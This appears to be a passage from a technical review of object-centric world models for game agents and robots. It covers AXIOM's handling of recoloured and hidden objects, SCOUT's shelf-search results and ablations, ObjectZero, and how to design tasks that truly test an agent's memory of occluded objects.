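Halfway through some runs, the designers changed the appearance of every object. Turning squares into circles and triangles did AXIOM little harm, but changing the colours often reduced its reward until it had relearned how the recoloured objects behave.

The difference arises because the second mixture model assigns each object a type using five numbers, three for colour and two for width and height. A circle is about as wide and tall as the square it replaces, so a new shape hardly changes these numbers, while a new colour can change three of them. In Explode, AXIOM created new types for the recoloured player and bombs, and wrongly assigned the bomber, now yellow, to the old player's type.

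The designers then made AXIOM ignore colour when identifying objects. This removed the drop in Explode, where the objects have different shapes, but made no difference in Hunt or Fruits, where some helpful and harmful objects share a shape. BBF seemed unaffected by either change, though perhaps only because it had learned little by then. DreamerV3 sometimes lost reward after a colour change and then recovered, as AXIOM did.

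### An object with no pixels

In AXIOM's equations, an object slot's new position normally combines the predicted position with evidence from the slot's pixels. If the object disappears, its slot has no pixels and the new position is the prediction alone, so a hidden ball could keep moving inside the model.

Belief in the ball fades, however. AXIOM estimates the probability q that an object is present with the approximate rule

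qₜ = 0.99 qₜ₋₁ + 0.01 oₜ

where oₜ is 1 if the slot has any pixels and 0 if it has none. After 69 frames without pixels, q has fallen by half. The rate is the same whether the object went behind a screen or off the edge of the picture. A second setting gives an absent object no chance of returning by itself, although new pixels can raise q again. The counter of frames without pixels lets AXIOM learn when an object that has left the screen tends to come back.

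It is less certain that the model can predict how a hidden object moves. The situation model includes whether the object is visible, so components learned from visible balls may fit a hidden ball badly. None of the ten games requires the player to remember something behind or inside another object, so the scores don't test how well the model tracks hidden objects.

### SCOUT: searching a crowded shelf

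*SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) tests a robot on tasks where hidden objects matter directly. The robot has to uncover a target at the back of a crowded shelf, or move an object into a marked area, by pushing and pulling whatever is in the way. In the main test, it gets up to five pictures with depth, taken from the front of the shelf, and then plans up to 12 actions without looking again.

A first network turns the pictures into slots, each with a position μ, a size σ and a probability p that the object exists. Sixteen extra slots stand for objects that no camera saw. The world model then predicts the effect of each action:

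μᵢ(t+1) = μᵢ(t) + mᵢ Δμᵢ, σᵢ(t+1) = σᵢ(t), pᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t)

Here mᵢ is 1 if object i moves and 0 if it doesn't, and Δμᵢ is its displacement. From about 24,000 simulated actions, with the true positions as labels, the model learns only how objects move and whether an action is physically possible. Each object's size and existence carry over by design, so an object can't vanish from the model when another slides in front of it.

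Keeping p unchanged until there are new observations is right for a shelf that only the robot touches. Raj and Xiao assume that nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so the rule would be wrong if someone took an object away. The robot also can't learn from a push that stops early, even though something unseen may have blocked it.

SCOUT plans by having a language model suggest which objects to move and in which direction, then searching two actions ahead with the world model. Its success rate in simulated trials was 80.8%, falling to 75.4% with unfamiliar objects and 76.8% with unfamiliar camera angles. The best alternative, which replaced SCOUT's transition model with ParticleFormer and kept the rest, scored 72.8%, 67.6% and 69.3% in the same three settings.

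Raj and Xiao also changed other parts of the system, which shows how much of the score comes from outside the transition model.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 80.8% |
| ParticleFormer as the transition model | 72.8% |
| No suggestions from the language model | 74.6% |
| Search only one action ahead | 70.6% |
| One camera view | 69.7% |
| True positions at the start | 87.8% |

The most common cause of failure was a wrong estimate of the hidden scene, which occurred in 7.6% of all trials. Wrong predictions of movement caused failures in another 5.2%, and in 4.8% the clutter left the robot no workable move. In a separate test, the first network found only 72.6% of hidden objects. The robot can often succeed anyway, since many of the missed objects are presumably not in its way. In 7% of trials, the model predicted success when the robot had failed, so those failures would have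 gone unnoticed.

SCOUT succeeded in 12 of 20 trials on a real Boston Dynamics robot. Three of the eight failures were physical, such as a slipping gripper. Another three came from perceiving the scene incorrectly, and two came from wrong predictions of movement.

### Do objects help the agent?

AXIOM differs from its rivals in nearly every respect, so its results can't show what the division into objects contributed. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) made a closer comparison in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They started from EfficientZeroV2, an agent that searches possible futures in a learned model of the whole scene, and replaced the whole-scene representation with slots. Their agent, ObjectZero, predicts each slot's next state by message passing. They trained its slot encoder beforehand on images from random play and froze it. They kept most other settings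 the same.

ObjectZero and DreamerV3 performed about equally at touching a target with a robot finger while avoiding other objects, and at lifting a block with a robot arm. ObjectZero learned the first task faster than the other agents and was slightly ahead of DreamerV3 on the second. Vakhitov and colleagues report these results as learning curves from three runs. Their main experiments don't include unfamiliar scenes, where slots might have been more useful, and neither task requires remembering a hidden object.

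Chapin and colleagues did test their robots on unfamiliar scenes. In the pushing task described earlier, the slot model SAVi was worse than R3M on familiar scenes but much better when irrelevant objects had new colours. In the lifting task, SAVi's success rate fell from 56% to 44% with new colours on irrelevant objects, 48% with new backgrounds and 51% with new sizes. Robots that used R3M or DINO, a general image model, scored zero throughout.

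Some of the robots that scored zero completed part of the task. The robot with R3M usually grasped the cube but then let go of it in the wrong place. No robot managed a third task, dropping the cube into a bin. The robot with SAVi carried the cube to the right place above the bin but didn't release it. Chapin and colleagues think that, with a single front camera, the model often represented the cube as already inside the bin. The success rate counts this the same as failing to find the bin.

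### When looking again replaces remembering

Most robots look at the scene repeatedly while they work, which limits the effect of a poor model's errors. Suppose a transition model's prediction for each push is off by 1 cm, always in the same direction. After SCOUT's 12 actions, an object pushed every time would be 12 cm from its predicted position, farther than the robot moves anything in one push. If the robot looks again after each action, the error never exceeds 1 cm. A predictor that loses track of a hidden ball within a third of a second, as V-JEPA 2's does, may still be good enough for a robot that looks ten times a second and never needs anything out of sight.

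Raj and Xiao measured this effect by running the same simulated tasks with a new look after every action.

| Method | Initial views only | New look after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Long-VLA | 52.3% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 55.5% | 63.2% |
| ParticleFormer | 72.8% | 82.3% |
| SCOUT | 80.8% | 86.3% |

The first two alternatives map images to actions without simulating the outcome. Raj and Xiao had to convert the continuous movements these produce into SCOUT's fixed set of pushes and pulls. Looking again helped all three alternatives more than it helped SCOUT. The gap between the two transition models shrank from 8 points to 4, which is within measurement uncertainty. Someone who ran only the second test could reasonably have concluded that the choice of transition model made no difference.

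Looking again corrects mistakes about the hidden scene as well as bad predictions. When SCOUT looked again, failures caused by mistakes about the hidden scene fell from 7.6% to 3.3% of trials, which accounts for most of its improvement. The new looks also lengthened the average trial from 10.4 to 24.2 seconds.

### Tasks that require memory

A task tests memory only if the agent needs information that it can't see when it acts and can't easily find out. A task that lets a robot lift cups until it finds a ball doesn't meet this condition. With three cups, a robot with no memory always succeeds, after two lifts on average. If only the first lift counts, it succeeds a third of the time. AXIOM's games, the Latent Particle World Model's cube pushing and iSEE's planning demonstration also fail to meet the condition.

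In all 26 tasks of the robotics benchmark *RoboMemArena* (2026), the next action depends on something no longer visible, and 11 of the tasks involve occlusion. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports that robots without memory sometimes manage one-step tasks but do much worse when similar-looking scenes have different histories. A real robot with added memory succeeded in 75% of shell-game trials.

Remembering where an object was hidden is easier than tracking it as it moves. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) includes a shell game in which the robot sees which of three cups hides the ball and then has to touch that cup. The cups don't move after the ball disappears, so the robot only needs to remember "left", "middle" or "right". It may not need an internal memory for this if it can start reaching while the ball is visible, because the position of its arm then indicates which cup to touch.

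An older experiment, in *Towards mental time travel* (2021), closed this loophole. A simulated agent, held in place, watched an object jump out of each of three identical boxes and go back in. After the lids closed, the agent had to turn its back, and it found out which object to look for only after turning. An agent with a hierarchical memory mastered the task with a 30-second delay after each object. An agent with an earlier transformer memory stayed near chance with these delays, and agents with a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) learned nothing even without delays. However, the boxes in this experiment also did not move.

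A test of tracking would have to move the container while the object is inside. An experimenter could hide a ball under one of three identical cups, swap the cups, tell the robot which object to find only after the last swap, and count only its first choice. In some trials, the experimenter would visibly remove the ball before the swaps, and the robot would have to report that no cup holds it. These trials would expose a model that always predicts that hidden objects will reappear. Repeating the test with transparent cups would show how many errors come from the robot's arm or planner rather than its memory.
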